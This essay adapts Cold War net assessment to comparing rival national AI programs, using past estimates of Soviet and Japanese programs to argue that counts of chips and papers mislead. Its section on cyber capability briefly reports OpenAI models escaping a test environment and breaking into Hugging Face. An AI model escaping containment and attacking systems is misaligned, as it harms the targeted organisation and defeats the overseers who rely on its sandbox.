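# Net assessment of rival national AI programs beyond counts of chips, papers and engineers

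## What net assessment is and why counts mislead

Net assessment is a method American defense analysts developed during the Cold War for comparing two rivals. The analyst judges how well each side could deal with the other in particular situations and over a span of years, taking into account how each side's organizations actually behave, including their bad habits. An inventory is a simpler count of what each side has. Military inventories cover soldiers, tanks and aircraft, while inventories for artificial intelligence (AI) usually cover chips, research papers, engineers, money and data centers.

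Two states with similar inventories can differ greatly in what they can do, so counts can mislead even though they are quick to compile and easy to compare. In May 1940 Germany attacked French and British forces that were about as large and well equipped as its own, and France signed an armistice about six weeks later. Turning resources into a working capability is called conversion, and much can be lost in the process. Conversion matters as much for a national AI program as for an army, and the size of a rival's chip stock is a poor guide to it.

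### Marshall's case against tables of forces

*Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall, 1966) explains why tables of forces fail. It was written at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that does much of its work for the US military. Marshall treated power as a relation between countries. It makes no clear sense to say that US forces were stronger in 1966 than in 1960, because other countries had also been arming. A useful estimate covers how well one country's forces could deal with another's in a range of contingencies, or specific situations in which the two might meet. The answer depends on where they would fight and which bases and supply lines are within reach. Marshall even doubted that power is transitive: if A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, A may still not be stronger than C. Any ranking of nations assumes transitivity, so without it there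 may be no correct order.

The yearbook of the Institute for Strategic Studies, a standard reference of the day, listed each country's population, defense budget, divisions, bombers and missiles and left the reader to judge the balance. Marshall thought the yearbook very useful, but he called the tabulation of forces "an evasion of the problem of estimating military power". Readers of such tables tend to assume that equal forces mean equal power, and Marshall gave France in 1940 as a counterexample. He did not want to discard the counts, which are inputs to an estimate, but it is a mistake to stop at them.

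He knew of two attempts to go further. In one, analysts drew lines on a map showing how far the United States and China could each keep a fixed number of units supplied at a standard level of activity with the existing transport. The two countries' reach was equal rather far into the Asian continent, even in terrain as difficult as India's northern borders, although many people had assumed that China would have the advantage everywhere near its borders. A count of divisions could not have shown this, because reach depended on roads and ports.

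The other attempt came from the cost-effectiveness studies that the Pentagon used to choose weapons. Analysts worked out how a given force would fare in each of several contingencies and then combined the results. Written as a formula, the combination Marshall suggested is

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v is how well the force does in one contingency and w reflects how likely and how important that contingency is. The weights are a matter of opinion, so two analysts who agree about the outcome of every battle can still prefer different forces. Marshall thought these studies the most developed estimates then available, and he still distrusted them, because they assumed that both sides would handle their forces equally well. Real wars, he wrote, come with "the usual amount of human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning".

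That assumption rested on a larger one. Analysts treated a government as if it were one person with clear aims who picks the best means to reach them. The paper's criticism of this view is the part that has aged best. Marshall and his colleague Joseph Loftus had reconstructed how Soviet forces developed from the end of the Second World War to the early 1960s. The history did not fit the usual explanation of Soviet weapons, which presumed a military doctrine and deduced the weapon from it. The Soviet Union began its atomic weapons, its missiles and its great effort in air defense under Stalin, when the military journals were stagnant. In the mid-1950s, after his death, officers debated doctrine at length but the forces hardly changed. Western readers also mistook a Soviet tank marshal's conservative articles for his personal convictions, when he was probably speaking for the Tank Forces in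 a fight over budgets.

When players in RAND's games designed forces for the Red and Blue sides under realistic budget limits, their designs were too tidy. They scrapped ineffective old systems quickly and served a single coherent policy, which no real military does. Marshall borrowed his explanation from studies of business firms. Lower levels of an organization pass only a few options up to the top, often in an order that favors one of them. Managers avoid uncertainty where they can. Organizations also draw lessons from one vivid past episode, then rule out whole classes of action because of it.

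Most of a military budget in any year goes to programs already under way, so an opponent's forces are fairly predictable four or five years ahead. Beyond that, a forecaster needs to know how the opponent's bureaucracy makes decisions, and Marshall said nobody knew that.

He also noticed that a military that measures itself against a rival's inventory tends to copy it, answering bombers with bombers when air defenses might serve better. The same habit affected diplomacy. At a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, the Western side wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while the Soviet side wanted to monitor ground forces in Central Europe. Each side could have inspected the forces it feared, but nobody proposed this trade because everyone assumed the goal was matching arrangements.

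The drawback of going beyond counts is that the results are harder to verify. Anyone with good photographs can check a count of bombers, but a judgment that the other side plans badly is much harder to check before a war, which leaves room for wishful thinking. Marshall's paper explains well what is wrong with existing estimates but offers little to replace them. An office in the Pentagon was given the job of finding a replacement.

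### The Office of Net Assessment

The Pentagon created the post of Director of Net Assessment in 1973, and Andrew Marshall held it from that November until January 2015. The Department of Defense (2026) describes the director's task as comparing the standing, trends and prospects of US military capabilities with those of other countries to identify threats and opportunities early. The office was small, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. The political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted in The New York Times (2025), wrote that many of its products were highly classified and that some went to only one or two readers. Its best-known study concerned the standoff between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe.

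Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who had worked with the office's practitioners, gives the fullest practical description of net assessment. Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, explained the name by analogy with net profit. Just as an accountant subtracts costs from revenue, the analyst sets one side's actions against the other's and looks at what remains. A threat estimate describes only the opponent, and a ranking puts countries in order on a common scale. Neither requires the analyst to work out what happens when the two sides act on each other.

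Bracken illustrates the problem with RAND studies from the 1950s that estimated how hard Soviet bombers could strike the United States. The analysts did not know that the Bison and Bear bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have crossed the Arctic. A handful of intelligence officials knew, but secrecy rules kept them from telling anyone. Pentagon readers had no reason to suspect that anything was missing, so they overestimated Soviet power and misjudged the risks the United States could take. Counting the bombers more carefully would not have helped, because the missing fact was about their engines.

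Bracken described net assessment as a practice, more like managing a business than doing chemistry, and identified six perspectives that practitioners learn to adopt. The foundation is to look at both sides together, and another is to deliberately choose a long time span. China's forces facing Taiwan changed little from year to year, but its missiles there increased from almost none to more than 800 over the twenty years to 2006. Reputations tend to lag behind such changes. In October 1941 the journalist John Gunther wrote that everyone knew Britain was the strongest military power in Asia, but within months Japan had shown otherwise.

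Rivals also compete in different ways, which the office's analysts called asymmetries. Bracken's example was General Motors, which in the 1970s watched Ford and Chrysler closely because they worked as it did, and missed Toyota and Nissan, which managed inventory and production differently. Like Marshall, he stressed the influence of bureaucracy. Prestigious Soviet design bureaus received a disproportionate share of the money, so a Western analyst who looked for a master plan behind each weapon would infer one that did not exist. The remaining perspectives are looking for problems that nobody is studying, and seeing strategy as many parts, including personnel and organization, that have to work together.

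Practitioners of net assessment rarely recommended a particular strategy, which Bracken considered the policymaker's job. They diagnosed the competition and set out what any good strategy would have to contain, using scenarios, war games, trend lines and considered judgment. They distrusted large computer models, whose builders often chose assumptions for convenience, and preferred to "model simple and think complex". Bracken's example of good work was a British calculation of fighter losses in 1940, which took two hours and helped persuade the British government to evacuate its army from France instead of reinforcing it.

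His account is an insider's, and most of its examples are successes. The office's supporters also point to its early attention to China. According to CNAS, its analysts concluded in the 1990s and after that Chinese leaders meant to build the means to overturn the existing order, while most of Washington expected China to settle into it. Because so much of the office's work is classified, outsiders cannot compare its successes with its failures. Its long dispute with the CIA over how much of a burden defense placed on the Soviet economy is one of the few cases with a public record.

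### Closure and partial return

On March 13, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of Net Assessment closed. His memo reassigned its staff, cancelled its contracts and asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild it, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Republican critics had accused the office of spending on projects outside its mission, and Senator Chuck Grassley welcomed a saving of more than $20 million a year (Fox News, 2025). Yang (2025), writing from a Singapore research institute, argued in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the closure would push the Pentagon toward short-term concerns and could strengthen China in a future confrontation. That is plausible but hard to show, because the office's high-risk research often had no immediate results even when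 it was running.

The office's current status is less clear. According to the encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment*, which relies on a Washington Post report of October 24, 2025, Hegseth later restored the office at a lower rank and with a smaller budget. Yet a Department of Defense list issued in August 2026 still records both the office and the director's post as abolished, with no mention of a return. The most likely explanation is that a smaller unit came back without the old senior post, since the list is a register of high positions and its final chapter also covers posts that have lost their rank.

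People outside the Office of Net Assessment can do a good deal of net assessment with public evidence. Bracken likened the method to investing, where everyone sees much the same published figures and some people draw far better conclusions from them. But the decisive fact may not be public, as the case of the Soviet engines shows.

### What a national AI program consists of

A national AI program has three main parts: companies, state bodies and military users. Companies build most of the leading models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. State bodies fund, regulate, test or buy AI. In the United States they include the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer. Cameron Stanley, who holds that Pentagon post, oversees the use of AI across military operations,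 according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Taps Cameron Stanley to Lead Applied AI* (2026). The military users are the armed forces, such as China's People's Liberation Army (PLA).

Unlike the Soviet state, which owned the bureaus that designed its bombers, the Pentagon depends on private AI firms that sell mostly to other customers. GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Taps Gavin Kliger as CDO Amid AI Push* describes a chief data officer whose job includes dealing directly with the leading AI companies. So the bureaucratic behavior that Marshall wanted analysts to study now includes that of companies and the offices that try to buy from them.

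Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI models. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models. Lag is the time one side takes to reach a level of capability after the other has reached it. If an American model passes a given benchmark score in January and a Chinese model passes it in August, the lag is seven months by that measure, though another benchmark may well give a different figure.

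A hypothetical case shows why compute alone settles little. Suppose that states A and B each own 500,000 identical chips. A keeps 80 percent of them working and gives 60 percent of the working chips to one company, which can then train a model on 240,000. B keeps half of its chips working and spreads them evenly over eight rival companies, so each has 31,250. A's leading company therefore has nearly eight times the compute of any company in B. If both states instead want to run an existing open-weight model for as many users as possible, no single company needs a large number of chips, and the relevant comparison is A's 400,000 working chips to B's 250,000, a ratio of 1.6. The balance between A and B depends on which contingency is being assessed.

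Open-weight models also let a state whose companies trail by many months adopt a rival's model within days of its release, and that state may use the model more widely than the country that trained it. A state's lag in building frontier models is therefore a poor guide to how far behind it is in their effects.

Most public evidence concerns China as seen from the United States, so that pair supplies the main example, but each step below applies to both sides and to any other pair of rivals:

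1. Learn how past estimates of rival technology programs went wrong.
2. Choose the question: which situation, over what period.
3. Turn counts of chips, papers and engineers into ranges.
4. Test the rival's models directly.
5. Correct for false and self-serving reports.
6. Judge whether each side's organizations can use what they have.
7. Estimate how fast AI spreads into the economy and the military.
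8. Judge how hard the leadership will push and for how long, a cousin of what RAND calls will to fight.
9. Combine the evidence into one estimate and check it.

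## What past estimates of rival technology programs got wrong

American officials have tried to judge rival technology programs since 1939, and enough of their old estimates are now public to compare with what the rivals really had. Some estimates were too high and others too low. When analysts were wrong, they had usually counted something real and then drawn a conclusion that the count could not support.

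### The German and Soviet atomic bombs

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and physicists who had fled to Britain and the United States soon feared a German atomic bomb. Germany had Werner Heisenberg and several other leading physicists, an army uranium project, the Czech uranium mines and, from 1940, the Norwegian plant that made most of the world's heavy water, which some reactors use. The Allies inferred from this that Germany had a serious bomb program, possibly ahead of their own.

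The large German atomic bomb program that the Allies feared did not exist. In 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and they kept the work small. Heisenberg and his colleagues never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did in December 1942. Germany spent the equivalent of about $2 million, while the American project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Allied investigators learned most of this in November 1944, when they found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg.

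British intelligence had doubted since early 1944 that Germany was doing any large-scale bomb work. The Americans preferred to assume the worst until they had proof to the contrary, which made sense when one mistake could lose the war. But a worst-case assumption is a precaution, and anyone who later reads it as an estimate will think the evidence was stronger than it was.

After the war, by contrast, American officials underestimated the Soviet program. In July 1949 their intelligence analysts expected the first Soviet bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. A CIA memorandum of September 20 still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, although American aircraft had already collected fallout from the test.

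General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had thought the Soviets might need twenty years. He reasoned that the United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade uranium ore, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. But Soviet managers mined poor ore in Central Asia, Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany with vast amounts of labor, much of it forced. Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge and gave the work priority over almost everything else. Spies, notably the physicist Klaus Fuchs, supplied the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. Two American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had come much closer in 1944, when they warned that any country with good technical resources could catch up in three or four years.

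The Soviet ore shortage was real, but it did not determine how quickly the Soviet Union built the bomb. An analyst who uses China's shortage of advanced chips to predict a delay of a specific number of years is reasoning as Groves did, and needs separate evidence on whether China can find substitutes, how much priority it gives the program, and what it can steal.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik that October. A month later the Gaither Committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that American bombers might be almost defenseless against Soviet missiles by 1959. Intelligence estimates from 1957 and 1958 allowed for 500 Soviet ICBMs by the early 1960s. A February 1960 estimate still projected 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961.

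In September 1961, using satellite photographs, U.S. analysts cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four operational launchers.

For most of this period analysts could not see deployed missiles, so they worked from test flights and from what Soviet factories could produce. Nikita Khrushchev's boasts seemed to confirm their estimates. The analysts were probably right about the factories, but they treated capacity as a forecast of deployment. The first Soviet ICBM needed an enormous launch site and hours of fueling, and Soviet leaders chose to build very few and wait for a better one. Interests also played a part. The US Air Force, which wanted missiles of its own, gave the highest figures, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

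### Costing the Soviet armed forces

A longer dispute concerned how much of its economy the Soviet Union spent on defense, which affected how long Moscow could keep competing. The Soviet government published a defense budget of 17 to 18 billion rubles a year in the 1970s. In 1980 that came to 2.8 percent of gross national product (GNP). Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, calls the official figure "a transparent lie." It left out most spending on weapons and military research.

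The CIA ignored the published Soviet budget and priced the Soviet forces item by item. Kerlin's *Military-Economic Estimating* explained the method to readers inside the government in the 1960s. Analysts counted the weapons that intelligence could observe, such as tanks, aircraft and ships. They gave American manufacturers the technical specifications of each Soviet weapon and asked what the Pentagon would have to pay for it. They then multiplied each price by the quantity and added up the results to get the cost of the Soviet program in dollars.

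Converting dollars to rubles was harder. Analysts knew the Soviet price of some aircraft and tanks. For other weapons a manufacturer worked out the cost using Soviet materials, Soviet plant and Soviet wages. Dividing the ruble price by the dollar price gave a ruble-dollar ratio, and the analysts applied one ratio to each broad category of weapon. They allowed for the fall in unit costs as a factory gains experience, and they took research spending from published Soviet science budgets. In short:

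ruble cost = sum of (quantity × dollar price × ruble-dollar ratio)

burden = ruble cost ÷ GNP in rubles

Suppose the Soviet army buys 1,000 tanks that would cost $200,000 each in the United States, or $200 million in total. At a ratio of 0.4 rubles to the dollar, the tanks cost the Soviet economy 80 million rubles. At a ratio of 0.8, they cost 160 million, so the burden doubles even though the army has the same tanks.

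Kerlin was answering an Air Force colonel who had dismissed the data as unusable. She conceded that the data had gaps, including an aircraft plant that analysts had missed for several years. But she argued that planners needed to know how the burden was changing more than its exact level, so a consistent method would be useful even if the level was somewhat off. That argument holds only if the errors stay constant and planners don't need to know how much strain the rival can bear.

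In September 1975 Andrew Marshall sent the staff of Congress's Joint Economic Committee a letter and a paper, issued by the Office of the Secretary of Defense (1975), that separated two questions officials often confused. The "size" of the Soviet military program meant how it compared with the American one, and dollars were a suitable measure. The "burden" meant how much of the Soviet economy the program took up, which only Soviet costs could measure. Marshall thought the CIA's dollar figures were too low but trusted the trend they showed, with Soviet programs exceeding American ones every year since 1971, and by at least 20 percent in 1974. He rejected the agency's estimate that the burden was 6 to 8 percent of GNP and thought 10 to 20 percent more likely.

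Part of his case concerned things analysts had failed to count. The Soviet education ministry paid 75,000 to 100,000 instructors to train schoolboys for military service. The Soviet Union also scattered civilian factories across remote regions, partly for security, and its troops in East Asia cost at least 50 percent more than similar troops elsewhere. A recent intelligence review had also found about 600,000 military personnel missing from earlier estimates.

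The ruble-dollar ratios were a bigger problem. The CIA assumed that Soviet arms factories were unusually efficient, which kept the ratios low. When its analysts examined cost data in open Soviet publications on merchant shipping, they found that the basic structure of a large warship cost more than twice as many rubles as they had thought. Marshall also cited new intelligence that total Soviet defense spending in several years had been about double the American estimates.

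Even a correct percentage, he added, would not show how Soviet leaders felt the cost. Spending that burdened one ministry funded another, and a steady share could feel heavier each year if leaders were failing to meet other goals. He was applying the argument about bureaucracies from his 1966 paper to spending.

The CIA conceded eight months later, in May 1976, and raised its estimate of the defense share to between 11 and 13 percent of GNP. According to Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, about 90 percent of the increase in rubles came from better knowledge of Soviet prices, and hardly any from the discovery of more weapons. The revision therefore meant that the Soviet armed forces were no stronger than previously thought, and that the economy behind them was less efficient. Many in Washington concluded instead that the CIA could not be trusted. Noren had worked on the estimates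 and has an interest in defending them, but his reasoning is sound.

After the CIA corrected its estimate of the level of Soviet defense spending, it got the trend wrong. It kept saying that spending was growing by 4 to 5 percent a year. Noren recounts that a 1982 review found weapons purchases had been flat since about 1975. The CIA published the new figures in 1983 despite strong resistance from its senior officials and the Defense Department, who objected because President Reagan's military buildup was accelerating. Disagreement continued for years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reported that the CIA estimated weapons purchases grew by about 1 percent a year in the early 1980s, while the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated 3 to 4 percent, though both by then dated the slowdown from 1974. Kerlin's defense therefore failed too, because the method had missed the slowdown,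 the most important change, for several years.

### What later evidence showed

The end of the Soviet Union did not settle the argument. For 1980, the year that Harrison compares in detail, the estimates fall into three groups:

- 2.8 percent of GNP, from the budget that Moscow published at the time.
- 7.9 percent, from fuller figures that Soviet officials released in 1989. A Swedish research institute had arrived at almost the same number independently.
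- 13 to 17 percent, from most of the Western specialists who had tried to reconstruct the hidden spending. The CIA's figure was 15.2 percent.

The 1989 figures left out items such as investment in arms factories and stocks held for wartime production. Former officials estimated that including them would have raised the 1989 share from 8.6 to 10 percent.

Harrison also examined a photocopied Soviet report, dated January 1981, that put defense spending for 1980 at 165.6 billion rubles, or about 27 percent of GNP. He could not trace its origin, and some of its figures were suspiciously neat, with maintenance of the armed forces taking exactly 40 percent of the five-year total and weapons exactly 25 percent. He scored its authenticity at 21 out of 40, "about what one would get by tossing a coin".

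Others also gave high estimates. Long (2018), in *Rubles, Dollars, and Power*, cites the Russian historian Irina Bystrova, who estimated that the military-industrial complex accounted for 75 percent of research and development and about 25 percent of the economy in the 1980s. Robert Gates, a senior CIA official at the time, privately guessed 25 to 40 percent.

Most careful estimates of the Soviet military's share of GNP fall within Marshall's range of 10 to 20 percent. The only one within the CIA's old range leaves out known military costs. Marshall was therefore very probably right that the CIA's figure was too low, though nobody can say what the exact share was. Soviet officials set prices by decree, which distorts any percentage calculated from them. A share of GNP can also hide the pressure on particular industries. The CIA estimated in the 1980s that weapons purchases took no more than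 7 percent of GNP but more than 25 percent of machinery output.

Analysts also disagree about whether the estimates helped anyone. Marshall and Abram Shulsky argued in 2018 that the numbers never conveyed a crisis. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found the same year that the CIA and academic economists had understood the Soviet decline well. Both sides quote Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA under President Carter. Turner told Congress in 1979 that low growth could squeeze Soviet resources "to the point where something has to give", but wrote in 1991 that neither he nor his analysts had ever reached that conclusion.

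Long finds the two positions closer than they look and judges that the intelligence was good enough to guide policy. The record supports him up to a point. CIA Director William Casey warned Reagan in October 1981 that Soviet leaders could not keep raising investment, arms spending and living standards at the same time. But in 1984 the agency wrongly judged that economic trouble was unlikely to bring widespread unrest or liberalization by 1990. It had also predicted in 1977 that Soviet oil output would peak at 550 to 600 million tons a year by the early 1980s and then fall sharply, but output reached 624 million tons in 1987. Noren says the agency was right about the flooded wells but underestimated both the reserves and Moscow's readiness to pour resources into Siberia. Groves had made a similar mistake about Soviet uranium.

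Some of the best evidence cost little to collect. In 1967 Gertrude Schroeder, a CIA economist working at the embassy in Moscow, went around the city dressed as a Soviet shopper. She concluded that the agency's price ratios made Soviet living standards look much better than they were.

### Team B

Intelligence analysts overestimated Soviet missiles in the 1950s, then forecast too few Soviet ICBMs through much of the 1960s. Critics made this record public in the mid-1970s. In 1976 CIA director George H. W. Bush let panels of outsiders examine the agency's secret evidence and write a competing estimate. The best known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was called Team B.

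Team B accused the CIA of counting hardware while ignoring Soviet aims, and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. This criticism of the CIA's method was fair, and close to what Marshall had written ten years earlier, but Team B's own predictions did badly. Pipes's panel suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. The panel also saw no sign that the economy was restraining Soviet strategic forces, although weapons purchases had already stopped growing. A companion panel judged Soviet missiles to be more accurate than the CIA later did.

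The oddest argument concerned submarines. Pipes's panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a new way of detecting American submarines without using sound. It suggested that such a system might already be in service, its secrecy explaining the silence. No such system ever came to light. Finding nothing should make an analyst less confident, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the analyst first gives the system a 20 percent chance of existing and thinks a search would find traces of a real system half the time. After an empty search the chance falls to

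(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 11 percent

It would stay at 20 percent only if the rival could hide the system perfectly, and no assumption about secrecy can push it higher.

Bush's officials made this kind of reasoning more likely by picking members already known for a darker view of the Soviet Union. The exercise therefore tested how hawks would interpret the evidence. A useful second team needs members who disagree with one another as well as with the first team.

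### Marshall's own record

Andrew Marshall contributed to Team B, and his record as a forecaster is mixed. He has many admirers. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015), a study of his early career, quotes a Chinese general who drafted his country's defense white papers as saying, "Our great hero was Andy Marshall in the Pentagon." The strongest dissent is *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a hostile review in The National Interest of the Marshall biography by Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, two former members of his staff.

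The reviewer's criticisms of Marshall begin with the missile gap. Marshall had seen secret intelligence on the small Soviet nuclear arsenal, so he should have known that the gap was a myth. But he apparently failed to persuade the Gaither Committee, which he advised, of this, and he worked on the side for Kennedy's campaign. He later argued that the Soviet Union used its strategic resources more efficiently than the United States did, which the reviewer considers plainly wrong. Although he complained about the CIA, he told the agency in 1991 that its cost estimates had been "the major foundation" of one of his office's most useful reports.

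These criticisms are not equally strong. The missile gap charge depends on what Marshall saw and when, which the reviewer has to infer. The point about efficiency needs care, because in 1975 Marshall argued that the CIA had overrated the efficiency of Soviet arms factories. He may still have overrated Soviet strategy. His estimate of the defense burden was closer to the truth than the CIA's had been, though he drew partly on the CIA's own new research, and the agency was already losing confidence in its figure.

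Funding ties make the praise of Marshall harder to assess. The reviewer notes that Marshall's office reportedly supplied about 40 percent of the budget of the institute where his two biographers worked. Long discloses that his first job in defense analysis was on a project that Marshall's office sponsored. Many of the people who know the record best have similar ties to Marshall.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

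In October 1981 Japan announced a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason by logical inference, understand speech and draw on large stores of knowledge. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry paid for it, and big electronics firms lent engineers. Japanese companies had just taken large shares of the world car and memory chip markets, and many Western observers inferred that Japan was about to do the same in artificial intelligence. In 1983 the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a widely read book urging a response.

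In response, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a Strategic Computing program in 1983 and planned to spend about $1 billion on it over ten years. Britain launched its Alvey program the same year, committing £350 million, of which the state paid £200 million. A group of American firms also set up a joint research company in Texas.

Japan's Fifth Generation computer project ended in 1992 after spending roughly $400 million. Its engineers built parallel machines that ran logic programs very fast, but ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that hardly anyone wanted special hardware. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry offered the software free to anyone. The US Strategic Computing program also fell well short of the machine intelligence its planners had promised, though it paid for useful research on parallel computing.

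Western observers had treated Japan's announced plan as a forecast. They had also assumed that Japan's reputation in manufacturing applied to a research problem that nobody knew how to solve. A less obvious error was to copy Japan's approach, as Marshall had seen bomber forces copy each other. Even if Japan had been ahead, nothing in its plan showed that large state programs were the right way to pursue AI.

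### Which way the errors run

| Case | Estimate | What proved true | Error about the rival's strength | Inference that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb, 1939–1944 | A serious program, perhaps in the lead | A small research project | Too high | From scientists and materials to a decision to build |
| Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1949 | Most likely mid-1953 | August 1949 | Too low | From scarce ore to a long delay |
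| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | 140–200 ICBMs by mid-1961 | About 4 | Too high | From factory capacity to deployment |
| Soviet defense burden, to 1975 | 6–8 percent of GNP | Probably 10–20 percent | Staying power too high | From American prices to Soviet costs |
| Growth of Soviet defense spending, 1976–1982 | 4–5 percent a year | Slower growth, with weapons purchases flat | Too high | From past trend to future |
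| Team B on Backfire bombers, 1976 | 500 by early 1984 | About 235 | Too high | From presumed aims to production |
| Soviet oil, 1977 | Sharp fall by the early 1980s | 624 million tons in 1987 | Too low | From failing wells to national output |
| Fifth Generation, 1981–1992 | Japanese leadership in AI | Machines with almost no buyers | Too high | From announced goals to results |

Six of the estimates overstated the rival's strength and two understated it. The CIA's estimate of the share of Soviet output spent on defense was too low, but it counts among the six because it made the Soviet Union look able to compete for longer than it could.

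The count is weak evidence about estimates in general, because these cases are famous for their large or expensive errors. An overestimate often leads to a big program and then an argument over the wasted money, which leaves plenty of records. An underestimate comes to light only if the rival does something surprising, so some have probably never been discovered. Good estimates attract little attention. Few people outside the field remember that the CIA correctly reported in the early 1960s that Soviet growth was slowing, which eased fears that the Soviet Union would soon overtake the United States. The table also leaves out wrong judgments about whether armies would fight well or hold out, as with Egypt in 1973, Afghanistan in 2021 and Ukraine in 2022.

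Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, raises the same difficulty about his own historical cases, which he did not choose at random. He also shows that the judgment of a case can depend on the measure used. German submarines sank nearly 730,000 tons of Allied shipping in November 1942, and the British physicist Patrick Blackett thought that such losses might delay the invasion of Europe until after 1944. But the historian Clay Blair concluded in 1998 that the submarines had never come close to cutting the Atlantic route.

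A fair test would compare every forecast in a long series, such as each year's estimate of Soviet missiles, with the outcome. Even this can mislead if the forecaster also estimates the outcome. In 1954 the CIA projected Soviet growth of 4.2 or 5.2 percent a year to 1975. The later figure of 5.1 percent is close to the higher projection, but it was also the CIA's.

One error in estimating Soviet weapons often contributed to the next. Surprise at the Soviet bomb in 1949 made analysts more willing to believe in a missile gap. Embarrassment over the gap probably contributed to the low forecasts of the 1960s, and those forecasts gave Team B grounds to challenge the official estimates. Always lowering the estimates would have reduced the error of 1960 but worsened that of 1949.

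## Choose the question before measuring anything

Officials in the 1970s argued over one figure for Soviet defense when they needed two, one for its size and one for its burden on the economy. People who ask "who is ahead in AI?" make the same mistake, because a country can lead in one kind of AI capability and trail in another.

Members of Congress asked their audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, for a way to compare American AI with other countries'. The method in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is to choose an outcome first, such as higher productivity or stronger national security, and then choose indicators for it. In GAO's worked example, policymakers want to help companies export AI, so the analysts compare countries' influence over global technical standards. They consider using membership of the International Organization for Standardization as an indicator.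 But the organization has three levels of membership, and a simple count would include countries that cannot vote because they are not full members.

### Five questions

An analyst assessing a rival's AI program may face at least five questions, and good evidence for answering one can be nearly useless for another.

| Question | Evidence that counts | Inventory that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the best released model? | The same tests, run by outsiders on both sides' models | Number of models released |
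| Who could gain a decisive lead in secret? | Compute under one organization's control, the gap between its internal and released models, and how soon rivals would notice | Public rankings of models |
| Who has the stronger cyber capability? | Attack and repair on realistic systems, by the people and models that would do the work | Number of known flaws or reported attacks |
| Whose military can use AI in a given conflict? | Exercises with ordinary units, and access to models and spare equipment in wartime | Budgets, contracts and demonstrations |
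| Whose economy gains most over ten years? | Use in ordinary firms, and output per hour worked | Investment and downloads |

The two sides' best released models are the easiest thing to compare, since anyone can run the same tests on them. Counting models is a poor substitute for that comparison. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), a study by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, counts 45 notable models released by American developers in 2025 and 31 by Chinese developers. Those totals look fairly close, but every model that advanced the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models 3 to 14 months behind.

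A leaderboard ranks only what companies have chosen to release, so it cannot reveal a secret lead, even a decisive one, meaning a lead so large that the rival could neither catch up nor defend itself in time. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the bank's clients, points out that neither governments nor companies have much reason to disclose their progress or limits. Many Americans learned how narrow the gap with China was only when DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

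Secrecy affects how long a lead lasts. Rivals can copy part of a released model's ability through distillation, training their own model on its outputs. They cannot distill a model they have no access to, so a hidden lead could outlast a public one unless somebody steals the model. But a hidden model earns no revenue to help fund the next one. The analyst also needs to know how much AI is speeding up the laboratory's own research, since that could lengthen a lead of a few months. Most of this evidence is private, so any estimate built on public sources should have a wide range.

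Cyber capability includes both attack and defense. Anthropic's Mythos, a model released in April 2026, can find unknown flaws in software and exploit them without human help. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, called this "one-way transparency", since Americans could see China's weaknesses but the Chinese could not see America's. But as JPMorganChase notes, scores of separate organizations with uneven skills run America's power grids, financial systems and hospitals, so the country that finds more flaws may also be slower to repair its own.

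A defender also needs a model it can use. In 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face first turned to leading American proprietary models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests. Hugging Face then contained the attack by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, according to Rhodium Group.

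An analyst assessing military use has to name the conflict first. A model that improves supply planning over a long war may make no difference in the first hour of a missile exchange. JPMorganChase sees no decisive shift in the military balance from AI so far, only gradual gains in intelligence, logistics and decision-making. Demonstrations are weak evidence of those gains. The US Air Force has shown that AI could pilot a U-2 spy plane and pick out enemy launchers in a simulated strike, but that is far short of squadrons relying on it.

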